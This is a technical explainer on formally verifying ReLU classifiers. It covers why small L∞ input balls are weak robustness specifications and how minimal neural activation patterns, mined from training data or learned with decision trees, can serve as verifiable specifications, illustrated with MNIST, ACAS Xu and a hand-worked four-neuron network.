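# Minimal neuron activation patterns as specifications for verifying neural network robustness

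## Why small input balls are weak specifications

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a set, not only on the inputs someone has tried. The exact statement to be proved, called the specification, defines the set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet on all of them. For image classifiers, the set is usually an input ball, which contains a reference image and every image that differs from it only slightly. The set can instead be defined by an activation pattern, which requires certain neurons in the network to be on and others to be off. A minimal pattern constrains only neurons that the proof needs. Researchers became interested in these patterns because input balls are too small to include the new images that a classifier receives in use.

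### ReLU networks and adversarial examples

The networks are feed-forward classifiers, which pass input numbers through layers of neurons in order and output one score per class. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero.

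A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 computes the sum 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the inputs 0.6 and 0.3, so it outputs 0.4 and counts as on. On the inputs 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is −0.3, so the neuron outputs 0 and is off. Every hidden neuron, meaning every neuron between the input and the final scores, is either on or off on each input.

For whole layers, with a weight matrix Wⁱ and a bias vector bⁱ for layer i, the computation is

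z¹ = W¹x + b¹, and zⁱ = Wⁱσ(zⁱ⁻¹) + bⁱ for i = 2, …, L.

The last vector, F(x) = zᴸ, holds the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the evidence below comes from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the network outputs ten scores, one for each digit.

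A classifier can do well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly, yet lands in another class. "Slightly" needs a measure, and the common choice is the L∞ distance: the largest change in any single coordinate. If no pixel changes by more than 0.05, the distance is at most 0.05, however many pixels change at once. The input ball of radius ε around x is then

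B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for every coordinate k }.

Despite its name it is a box, with sides of length 2ε. For a reference input x that the network assigns to class i, the robustness statement, in the form used by Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, is

F(x′)ᵢ − F(x′)ⱼ > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every class j ≠ i.

Class i must keep the highest score everywhere in the ball. A single adversarial example inside the ball makes the statement false.

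### What a verifier does

Testing cannot establish the robustness statement, because the ball contains infinitely many points. A verifier is a program that checks all of them at once. It encodes the network and the ball as a system of constraints (the weighted sums, the ReLUs, and the bounds on each pixel) and adds the negation of the desired conclusion, for example that class 8 scores at least as high as class 1. If the system has no solution, the verifier has proved that the network does not classify any image in the ball as an 8. Any solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network.

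The third possible answer is that the tool runs out of time or gives up, and "timed out" will refer to both. This answer carries no information about whether the statement is true, and it scores nothing in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the other scores: a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Some verifiers are complete, which means that with enough time they always reach a proof or a counterexample. Others replace each ReLU with simpler linear bounds, which makes them much faster, but they can end without a verdict on a true statement.

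Verifiers time out partly because the problem itself is NP-hard. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017). NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which all known methods need exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty here comes from the neurons' on and off states. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy. But a network with four layers of 256 neurons has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of states. Small balls are often manageable because most neurons cannot change state within them.

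Edoardo Manino contributed a benchmark to the 2026 competition that is meant to catch bugs in verifiers but also clearly illustrates the hardness. It turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into questions about ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs.

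One construction of that size gives each clause a neuron that outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For the clause above, this neuron is σ(b − a − c). The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Each variable x also gets two neurons, combined as σ(x) − σ(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms, and requiring it to be at most zero rules out fractional values. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second at most zero is therefore a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that always answered quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

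### Why nobody can write down the region by hand

A verifier checks a network against a specification that a person has to supply. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, split a specification into a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must meet whenever the input meets the precondition. If a digit classifier should recognize a 1, it is easy to write the postcondition that the score for 1 is the highest. The natural precondition, "the image shows a 1", is harder to specify.

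In some applications, people can write useful preconditions. One example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advice to aircraft to avoid collisions. The networks have five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and verification researchers have for years used ten properties stated in terms of those inputs. But each property covers only part of what a network should do. For one kind of head-on encounter, Geng, Wang and colleagues plot the states in which the right advice is a weak left turn, and they consider the region too irregular to define manually in practice.

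Correct inputs are much harder to define for images. A definition of a handwritten "1" would need conditions on 784 grey values that admit strokes that are upright or slanted, thick or thin, with or without a foot, and shifted slightly left or right, while still excluding every 7. Anyone who had such conditions could use them to recognise the digit and would not need a network. Geng and colleagues argue more generally in their 2023 paper that specifying the correct inputs directly is no easier than programming a solution to the learning problem. The 2025 paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since people use machine learning exactly where they lack a precise definition, but verification requires one. The difficulty also arises outside images. Chaudhary and colleagues report that manual specifications for networks that control things like video streaming are hard to design, prone to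 error and limited to corner cases.

The input ball avoids the problem by taking the definition from data. If an image has been labelled as a 1, nearby images presumably show a 1 too. Geng, Le and colleagues call this approach "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting because, like a model that has memorised its training set, it is right about the examples but useless for anything else.

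### How far a ball reaches

Their illustration uses three images. The first is a test image of a 1. The second is the training image closest to it, at an L∞ distance of 0.5294, so at least one pixel differs by about half the range from black to white. The third, which the network classifies as an 8, is an adversarial example within 0.2 of the training image.

A ball around the training image must have a radius of at least 0.5294 to contain the test image. But a ball of radius 0.2 already contains the adversarial example, so the robustness statement is false. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would report a counterexample. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* uses the term "critical ε" for the largest radius at which the statement still holds for an input. Better verification tools can measure this radius more exactly but cannot increase it, because it is a property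 of the network and the image.

Geng and colleagues used a verifier to check the ball of radius 0.2 around an image of a 1 against each of the nine other digits separately. The verifier found counterexamples for three digits and reached its ten-minute limit on the other six, so it produced no proofs.

A different network might do better, since developers can train for robustness and push adversarial examples further from the data. On harder images, however, this training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where one network design reaches 83.54% accuracy when trained for a radius of 2/255 but 57.19% when trained for 8/255, which is still only about 0.03. No training method can achieve robustness at a radius of 0.5294, because a uniformly mid-grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within 0.5 of every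 image. If balls of that radius around a 1 and around a 7 both satisfied the robustness statement, the network would have to classify the same grey image as both a 1 and a 7.

Geng and colleagues computed the L∞ distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label, and in every class the smallest distance is well above 0.05. A ball of radius 0.05 around any image therefore contains no other image of the same digit, so proving such balls robust for the entire training set would cover no correctly labelled test image. The 2025 paper reports that even balls of radius ε = 0.2 cover none of the test images. More reference images would shrink these distances somewhat, but MNIST's 60,000 training images have not been enough.

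Part of the reason is the distance measure. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, giving a distance close to 1, though a reader would barely notice the change. An adversarial change can alter all 784 pixels slightly and stay at a distance of 0.2. By this measure, the misclassified image is closer to the training image than an ordinary image of the digit 1 is.

### Which radii the competition uses

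The two papers also compare these distances with the radii used in VNN-COMP. The 2023 paper gives 0.05 as the largest ε in the 2021 competition, while the 2025 paper gives 0.2 as the largest in 2024.

The first figure is right for MNIST. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks used ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, and the other MNIST benchmarks used at most 0.04. The figure may be slightly low as a maximum over all image benchmarks, because one CIFAR-10 set allowed radii up to 16/255, or about 0.063.

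The second figure, 0.2 as the competition's maximum radius, is harder to support. The 2025 paper cites the competition report by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, whose benchmark descriptions include no image ball of that radius. The entry for the set that contains MNIST networks gives no ε at all. Perturbations of up to 40% do occur, but in a benchmark on sensor readings from mechanical components, where only 2 to 16 of the inputs vary. It seems safer to treat 0.2 as a generous radius chosen for the 2025 paper's tests than as the competition's maximum. Radii have not grown since then either, as a new image benchmark in the 2026 competition draws on networks with ε between 1/255 and 8/255.

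### What balls are good for

Input balls are still reasonable specifications at small radii, where it is hard to dispute the assumption that changing each pixel by a few percent does not change which digit the image shows. The assumption weakens as the radius grows, and it is false at 0.5, where the ball includes the plain grey image. It also covers only one kind of similarity. Geng, Le and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether an image and a crop of it, or two sentences that differ by a synonym, should count as similar.

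Balls also let researchers compare methods. A competition can give every tool the same network, image, value of ε and time limit. Because the ball depends only on the image and the radius, researchers can also compare the robustness of two networks on the same ball. Geng and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for replacing balls as specifications, still consider them a fair and effective testbed for robustness.

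A region that covers most images of the digit 1, including unseen ones, must contain images whose pixels differ widely and exclude adversarial examples that are much closer to some of those images. A box around one image cannot do both. The states of the hidden neurons are a more promising basis for a specification, since images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same neurons on and off even when they are far apart in pixel values.

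## Activation patterns and the input regions they describe

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues proposed describing sets of inputs by the on and off states they produce in a network's hidden neurons. The idea has a parallel in program analysis. Inputs that switch the same ReLUs on and off go through the same calculation, just as inputs that take the same branches through a program's if-statements do.

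The paper explains the idea on a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, small enough to work out completely by hand. All biases are zero. The network computes

a = σ(x₁ − x₂), b = σ(x₁ + x₂),

c = σ(0.5a − 0.2b), d = σ(−0.5a + 0.1b),

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c.

The network predicts class 1 if y₁ > y₂ and class 2 if y₂ > y₁. On the input (1, −1), a is 2 and b is 0. The weighted sum is then 1 for c and −1 for d, so c is 1, d is 0, and the scores are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1. The network therefore predicts class 1, with a and c on and b and d off.

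### States, patterns and regions

An activation pattern marks each hidden neuron as 1 (on), 0 (off) or * (either). With the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, the pattern ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ requires a to be on and b to be off, and leaves c and d free. Neurons marked 0 or 1 are constrained, and the size of a pattern is the number of constrained neurons, here two. A full pattern has no stars. Every input produces exactly one full pattern; the input (1, −1) produces ⟨1,0,1,0⟩. A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ full patterns and 3ᴺ patterns in total, or 16 and 81 for this network.

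A neuron whose weighted sum is exactly zero outputs zero, so it counts as off. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) uses the same convention because it makes the regions of different full patterns disjoint and ensures that together they cover the whole input space. Some mathematical work instead excludes inputs where a sum is zero. This is harmless for counting regions, but a proof about every input has to include those inputs.

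The pattern region of P is the set of all inputs whose neuron states agree with P. If sᵢ(x) is the state of neuron i on input x, then

R(P) = { x : sᵢ(x) = Pᵢ for every neuron i with Pᵢ ≠ * }.

The robustness statement for input balls carries over with this region in place of the ball. P is a verified pattern for class k if there is a proof that

F(x)ₖ − F(x)ⱼ > 0 for every x in R(P) and every class j ≠ k.

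Under this definition, the region depends only on the network's weights and the chosen neuron states, not on a reference image. It can extend across the whole input space.

Researchers write patterns in several equivalent ways. Gopinath and colleagues call them decision patterns and treat them as functions that assign "on" or "off" to some of the neurons. In 2023 Geng and colleagues used a pair of sets, one of neurons that must be on and one of neurons that must be off, and in 2025 they changed to the row of symbols used here. Gopinath's group studied patterns that constrain all neurons up to some depth, and patterns confined to one intermediate layer, often with many patterns for the same class. Geng's group instead looks for a single pattern per class, which may constrain neurons anywhere in the network and should fit a large share of that class's images.

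### Coarser patterns have larger regions

A pattern is coarser than another if it results from changing some of the other's 0s and 1s to stars, and the other is then finer. In the sequence

⟨*,*,*,*⟩, ⟨1,0,*,*⟩, ⟨1,0,1,*⟩, ⟨1,0,1,0⟩

every pattern is coarser than those to its right. Some pairs are not comparable at all: ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ and ⟨1,1,*,*⟩ disagree about b, so adding stars to one never produces the other. Readers who turn to the original papers should watch the symbol ≤, since Geng's group put the finer pattern on its left in 2023 and the coarser pattern on its left in 2025.

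Freeing a neuron means changing its 0 or 1 to a star, which removes that neuron's condition on the input. An input belongs to the pattern region only if it meets all the conditions, so freeing a neuron either enlarges the region or leaves it unchanged. The coarsest pattern has no conditions, and its region is the entire input space.

Verification is therefore monotone. Suppose P is verified for class 1 and Q is finer than P. Every input in the region of Q also lies in the region of P, where the network always predicts class 1, so Q is verified without a separate proof. If the network assigns an input in the region of Q to another class, that input is a counterexample to Q and to every coarser pattern. The same holds if both regions are restricted to the same input ball.

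A single proof or counterexample can thus settle many patterns at once, while a timeout settles none.

Gopinath's group relied on this property when they examined one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They had learned a pattern in the fifth layer for the advice "clear of conflict" but could not prove it. After they constrained more neurons in that layer, bringing the total to 48, the proof took five minutes. Adding constraints cannot make a true statement false, but it shrinks the region the statement covers.

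Taken too far, this produces patterns with empty regions. In the four-neuron network, c is on only if a > 0.4b, and d is on only if a < 0.2b. Neither a nor b can be negative, so c and d are never on together, and no input fits ⟨*,*,1,1⟩. Any statement about every input in an empty set is true, so this pattern is verified for both class 1 and class 2. Finding one real input that fits a pattern proves that its region is not empty.

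### When a region is convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. An input ball is convex, and so is any set defined by linear inequalities. Gopinath and colleagues prove that a pattern region is convex if the pattern also constrains every neuron that feeds into its constrained neurons, directly or through other neurons. Such patterns can be called closed. In the example, ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ is closed because a and b receive only the inputs, but ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ is not, because it constrains c without constraining a and b, which feed into c.

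The theorem also gives the form of the region. For a closed pattern P it consists of all x with

Wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0 for every neuron i that P sets to 1, and

Wⱼ · x + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every neuron j that P sets to 0,

where the vectors W and the numbers b follow from the network's weights and biases.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so requiring it to be on or off imposes one linear inequality on the input x. Fixing the state of a neuron in a later layer also imposes one linear inequality, provided the pattern already fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into it. Those that are off output zero, and those that are on output their own weighted sums, which the previous step has already expressed as linear functions of x (plus a constant, if there are biases). A weighted sum of these outputs is again a linear function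 of x. Repeating this step covers every layer.

In the example, suppose a and b are both on. Then the weighted sum for c is

0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂,

so c is on exactly if x₂ < (3/7)x₁. If a is on but b is off, the sum is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and the condition for c becomes x₂ < x₁. The neuron has not changed, but its condition on the inputs depends on the states of the neurons before it. If the pattern leaves those states free, no single linear inequality describes "c is on", and the proof does not apply.

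Full patterns are always closed, so their regions are always convex. They also fix the state of every neuron, which makes the network linear within each region. A verifier therefore needs only linear programming, a standard and fast method for optimising a linear function under linear inequalities. If a closed pattern leaves later neurons free, its region is still convex, but the network may not be linear there, so linear programming may not be enough.

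### The six full patterns of the example

Only six of the 16 full patterns occur in the four-neuron network. If only a is on, c receives a positive sum and d a negative one, so the pattern is ⟨1,0,1,0⟩. If only b is on, the signs are reversed and the pattern is ⟨0,1,0,1⟩. If a and b are both off, c and d receive exactly zero and are also off. If a and b are both on, the direction of the input determines whether c, d or neither is on.

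The table gives the inequalities and the value of y₁ for each region; y₂ is always −y₁. The last column gives the region's share of the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2.

| a, b, c, d | Inputs | y₁ | Result | Share of square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | x₂ < x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | class 1 | 25.0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | −x₁ < x₂ < (3/7)x₁ | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | class 1 | 17.9% |
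| 1, 1, 0, 0 | x₁ > 0 and (3/7)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ (2/3)x₁ | 0 | tie | 3.0% |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | (2/3)x₁ < x₂ < x₁ | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | class 2 | 4.2% |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ > −x₁ | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | class 2 | 25.0% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0 | tie | 25.0% |

Ties count as failures because a verified pattern requires one score to be strictly higher. Ties cover more than a quarter of the square only because this network has no biases and its two scores always add up to zero.

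All six regions are wedges with their tip at the origin. The same holds for every ReLU network without biases, because multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by the same number, so no neuron changes state (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026, *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*). The shares in the table are therefore the same for any square centred on the origin.

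Each of these full patterns leads to a single result, but a full pattern in a larger network may lead to more than one. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with 22 hidden neurons to predict diabetes from medical measurements. Of the roughly 4.2 million possible full patterns, their training data produced 127. They took one input for each and checked whether every input with the same full pattern received the same prediction. In 53 cases, the boundary between the two classes ran through the region, so the predictions differed. By monotonicity, no coarser pattern could be verified in those cases either.

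Gopinath and colleagues handle such cases by adding the desired output condition to the pattern. The scores are linear within the region of a full pattern, so the condition "class 1 scores higher" is another linear inequality there, and the remaining region is still convex. But this only cuts one small region along the class boundary and gives no way to enlarge it.

### Other patterns describe unions of convex regions

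The region of a pattern that is not closed can be divided into convex pieces by fixing the states of all the free neurons that feed into constrained ones. Each combination of states gives a closed pattern, so its region is convex, and every input in the original region belongs to exactly one of these patterns. With k such free neurons, the original region is a union of at most 2ᵏ nonempty convex pieces.

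The pattern ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ leaves four ways to fill in a and b. Two, ⟨0,1,1,*⟩ and ⟨0,0,1,*⟩, have empty regions because c cannot be on while a is off. The other two give the wedges of ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ and ⟨1,1,1,0⟩, which share an edge. Their union also happens to be convex. Its boundary bends at the origin, following x₂ = x₁ to the left and x₂ = (3/7)x₁ to the right.

Bends like this are typical of later layers. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call the boundary between a neuron's on and off states a "bent hyperplane". A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line or flat plane. The boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

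The pattern ⟨*,*,*,0⟩ requires only that d is off. Its region is not convex, because a straight line between two inputs in the region can leave it and come back. For example, (−1, 0) and (1, 0.5) are both in the region, but at their midpoint, (0, 0.25), a is 0, b is 0.25 and d is 0.025, so d is on.

Non-convex regions are harder to analyse, but they can group inputs that no single convex region of the same class could contain, so Gopinath's group also studied patterns within a single layer. They compared the two approaches on a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. For the digit 6, a closed pattern with 11 constrained neurons fitted 3,904 images, while a pattern of only six neurons in the seventh layer fitted 5,145. Some closed patterns were far narrower, such as one for the digit 9 that constrained all 100 neurons and fitted a single image. The comparison is limited because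 decision trees produced the single-layer patterns from data, and a pattern that fits thousands of images may still fail verification.

The fifth-layer pattern from ACAS Xu constrains only one layer, but the region it describes contains many convex pieces. Gopinath and colleagues took inputs that fitted the pattern and recorded the states of all neurons in the earlier layers as well, which gave them closed patterns that each describe a convex region. They proved 3,600 of these separately, each in about a minute on average.

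Hanin and Rolnick's title might suggest that the number of pieces stays manageable in general. For a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, whose weights and biases are in no special alignment, the number of full patterns that occur is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. Four neurons and two inputs give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. For deeper networks, the authors proved that the average number at the start of training grows roughly like the number of neurons raised to the power n, and not exponentially with depth. They also trained networks on MNIST and counted patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. A network with N neurons had about N²/2 patterns on such a slice, and training changed the number little. With three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800, against 2⁶⁰ conceivable full patterns.

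These counts are low only because the slices have two dimensions. With 784 inputs and a single layer of 1,024 neurons, the formula gives almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable patterns. Verification of image classifiers cannot rely on most combinations of states being impossible, and the region for a pattern that leaves hundreds of early neurons free may consist of an extremely large number of pieces.

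The more recent *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that can also compare a neuron's value with thresholds other than zero, for example requiring it to be at most 5.02. Such a rule still describes a convex set of values at its own layer and a union of convex regions in the input space. On and off states are the special case in which every threshold is zero, and searches for minimal patterns still use only these states.

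### Which freed neurons enlarge the region

The four-neuron network allows an exact comparison of how much of the input space each kind of specification covers, again measured as a share of the square from −2 to 2.

As the radius of the input ball around (1, −1), which is a box, grows, its upper left corner moves towards the origin. At radius 1 the corner reaches the origin, where the scores tie. Every smaller radius gives a true robustness statement, so the ball can come arbitrarily close to filling the box from (0, −2) to (2, 0), which is 25% of the square.

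The table compares this ball with several patterns that (1, −1) fits. "Verified" refers to class 1.

| Region | Constrained neurons | Share of square | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around (1, −1), radius just under 1 | none | 25.0% | yes |
| ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ | 4 | 25.0% | yes |
| ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ | 2 | 25.0% | yes |
| ⟨*,*,1,0⟩ | 2 | 42.9% | yes |
| ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ | 1 | 42.9% | yes |
| ⟨1,*,*,0⟩ | 2 | 45.8% | no, includes ties |
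| ⟨1,*,*,*⟩ | 1 | 50.0% | no, includes class 2 |

The ball and ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ cover equal areas but overlap in only half of that area. The equality also depends on the size of the square. If the square ran from −10 to 10, the same ball would fill 1% of it, while ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ would still fill 25%, because the wedge continues outwards without end.

A ball covers much less when its center is near a class boundary. The point (1, 0.4) is barely in class 1, since c is 0.02 there. The radius of a ball around it must stay below 0.02, so the ball covers at most 0.01% of the square. The region of ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ contains this point and every other input of class 1. Geng and colleagues give a similar example with a network of six neurons that separates 20 points in the plane. All ten training points of one class fit the pattern ⟨1,*,0,1,0,1⟩, but one lies so close to the edge of the pattern region that only a small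 box around it stays inside.

Relaxing ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ to ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ halves the number of constrained neurons but does not change the region. When a is on and b is off, c must be on and d must be off, so constraining c and d excludes no further inputs. The condition on d in ⟨*,*,1,0⟩ is also redundant, because c and d are never on together. Freeing a neuron enlarges the region only if the remaining constraints do not already imply its state.

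Freeing a and b in ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ enlarges the region from 25% to 42.9% of the square. Because c is on, a must still be on, but b can now be on or off. The region therefore gains the wedge of ⟨1,1,1,0⟩ and contains all of class 1. Freeing d as well gives ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ and leaves the region unchanged.

The number of neurons a pattern constrains is therefore only a rough guide to the size of its region. ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ and ⟨*,*,1,0⟩ both constrain two neurons, but the first covers 25% of the square and the second 42.9%. The number also doesn't determine whether a pattern verifies. ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ and ⟨1,*,*,*⟩ each constrain one neuron, but only the first verifies, because the region of the second contains (4, 3), which the network assigns to class 2.

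A verified pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its constrained neurons makes verification fail. Both ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ and ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ are minimal. Freeing a in ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ admits (−1, 0), where the scores tie, and freeing b admits (4, 3). A smallest pattern is a verified pattern with the fewest constrained neurons. For class 1 that is ⟨*,*,1,*⟩, because the pattern with no constraints fails. The search that Gopinath and colleagues describe is limited to closed patterns, so from (1, −1) it returns ⟨1,0,*,*⟩. That result is convex and minimal, but it excludes the class 1 inputs that switch b on, about two fifths of the class.

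## Getting and verifying a starting pattern

You can check all 81 patterns of four neurons by hand, but a network with 1,024 hidden neurons has 3¹⁰²⁴, so a search for a minimal pattern needs a starting pattern. The starting pattern has to be specific enough to verify, because freeing neurons can never turn a failed pattern into a verified one. It should also fit many images of the class. Geng and colleagues get such a pattern by counting neuron states on the training data.

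### Mining a pattern by counting

To mine a pattern for the digit 1, they run every training image labelled 1 through the network and count, for each hidden neuron, how many of these images switch it on. They also choose an agreement threshold δ, say 0.99. A neuron that is on for at least 99% of the images gets a 1 in the pattern, a neuron that is on for at most 1% gets a 0, and all others get a star. If neuron i is on for cᵢ of the n images, then

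Pᵢ = 1 if cᵢ/n ≥ δ, Pᵢ = 0 if cᵢ/n ≤ 1 − δ, and Pᵢ = * otherwise.

The threshold must be above 0.5, since at 0.5 a neuron that is on for exactly half of the images would meet both conditions. Mining takes one pass through the class's training images and no verifier calls.

The six-neuron network from the 2023 paper shows the count on a small scale. The ten training points of one of its two classes produce three full patterns:

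| Full pattern | Training points |
|---|---|
| ⟨1,1,0,0,1,0⟩ | 7 |
| ⟨0,1,0,0,1,0⟩ | 2 |
| ⟨1,1,0,0,1,1⟩ | 1 |

The four middle neurons have the same state on all ten points, the first neuron is on for eight points, and the sixth is on for one. With δ = 1.00, the mined pattern is therefore ⟨*,1,0,0,1,*⟩, which all ten points fit. (The paper prints it as ⟨*,1,0,1,0,*⟩, evidently a misprint, because no point of the class has those states.) Lowering δ to 0.9 adds the sixth neuron's off state, giving ⟨*,1,0,0,1,0⟩, which nine points fit. Lowering δ to 0.8 also adds the first neuron's on state, giving ⟨1,1,0,0,1,0⟩, which seven points fit.

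At δ = 0.8, each constrained neuron has the required state on at least 80% of the points, but only 70% of the points meet all the conditions. Geng and colleagues want at least a fraction δ of the class to match the whole pattern, and they acknowledge that counting neurons one at a time only approximates this. The gap can be large when a pattern constrains hundreds of neurons, because each may exclude a different 1% of the images.

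The mined pattern may even fit none of the training inputs. If three inputs produce the states ⟨1,1,0⟩, ⟨1,0,1⟩ and ⟨0,1,1⟩, each neuron is on for two of the three, so δ = 0.6 gives the pattern ⟨1,1,1⟩, which none of them fits. A pattern that no possible input fits can be verified for any class, so it helps to check that at least one real image fits before starting a proof.

### Choosing the agreement threshold

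Lowering δ makes the mined pattern finer. A neuron that reaches 99% agreement also reaches 95%, so every constrained neuron stays constrained to the same state, and more neurons may be added. The region therefore cannot grow, so a proof at one value of δ also holds at every lower value. The papers call δ the "relaxing factor" and describe a move from 1.00 to 0.99 as relaxing the pattern, although it can only add constraints.

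Geng and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images fit the pattern mined for each digit. The table gives their counts for the digit 0, which has 980 test images, and the sums over all ten digits.

| δ | Images of 0 that fit | Other digits that fit the pattern for 0 | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Fits to another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
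| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

When δ is lowered from 1.00 to 0.99, the pattern loses about a fifth of the zeros but also excludes 19 of the 20 images of other digits. Below 0.99, there are almost no images of other digits left to exclude, and the pattern quickly loses the images it should cover. At δ = 0.90, only 24 of the 892 test images of a 5 fit their own pattern.

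Some images that fit another digit's pattern may have the wrong label. Geng and colleagues show some of them in an appendix and argue that a human reader would often agree with the network's classification. Their best-known example is an image labelled 7 that fits "our verified NAP (for digit 1)", where NAP means neural activation pattern. It is unclear which pattern they mean, because their counts include no image of another digit that fits the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99.

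The mining step allows some disagreement because training images can be mislabelled or misclassified. With δ = 1.00, every training image of the class fits the mined pattern, including any that the network misclassifies. Each misclassified image is a counterexample, so the pattern can pass verification only if the network classifies all of the class's training images correctly.

A pattern mined at δ = 0.99 still constrains most of the network's neurons. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, Geng and colleagues report in 2025 that the patterns for 0, 1 and 4 constrain 751, 745 and 712 of the 1,024 neurons. They also report that the patterns cover 71.51% of the test images for 0 and 70.11% for 1, compared with 79.1% and 84.5% in the 2023 counts. The method and threshold are the same, so figures for mined patterns seem to depend on details that the papers do not give.

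### Candidates from decision trees

Counting yields one pattern per class and doesn't account for how neurons combine. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues had already used decision trees, which can produce many patterns per class. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of questions, and here each question is whether a certain neuron is on. The researchers chose one layer, ran a large set of inputs through the network, and recorded the states of that layer's neurons and the network's prediction for each input. They then trained a tree to predict the network's output from these states.

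Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a pattern that constrains the neurons along the way. The researchers discard any path whose inputs did not all receive the same prediction, rank the remaining paths by how many inputs follow them, and check them with a verifier. The tree is trained on the network's predictions rather than the labels, so a misclassified image counts towards the class the network gave it.

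They illustrate the method with five inputs to the four-neuron network from the previous section and the states of its first layer:

| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Both inputs with a on and b off belong to class 1, which gives the candidate ⟨1,0,*,*⟩. The inputs with both neurons on belong to different classes, so that path gives no candidate. The candidate ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ is a verified pattern, but the five inputs alone could not prove this. A tree that split on b first would have stopped at the branch where b is off, since both inputs there are in class 1. The resulting pattern ⟨*,0,*,*⟩ agrees with all five inputs but is wrong, because it admits (−1, 0), where the scores tie.

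When the verifier finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues add constraints in two steps. They first constrain every neuron in the layer whose state is the same on all known inputs that fit the pattern, which amounts to mining that layer at δ = 1.00. If the proof still fails, they constrain the whole layer to the states produced by a single input, and if that also fails, they drop the pattern. The fifth-layer pattern for ACAS Xu began as a tree path that fit about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs, and the proof succeeded only after both steps.

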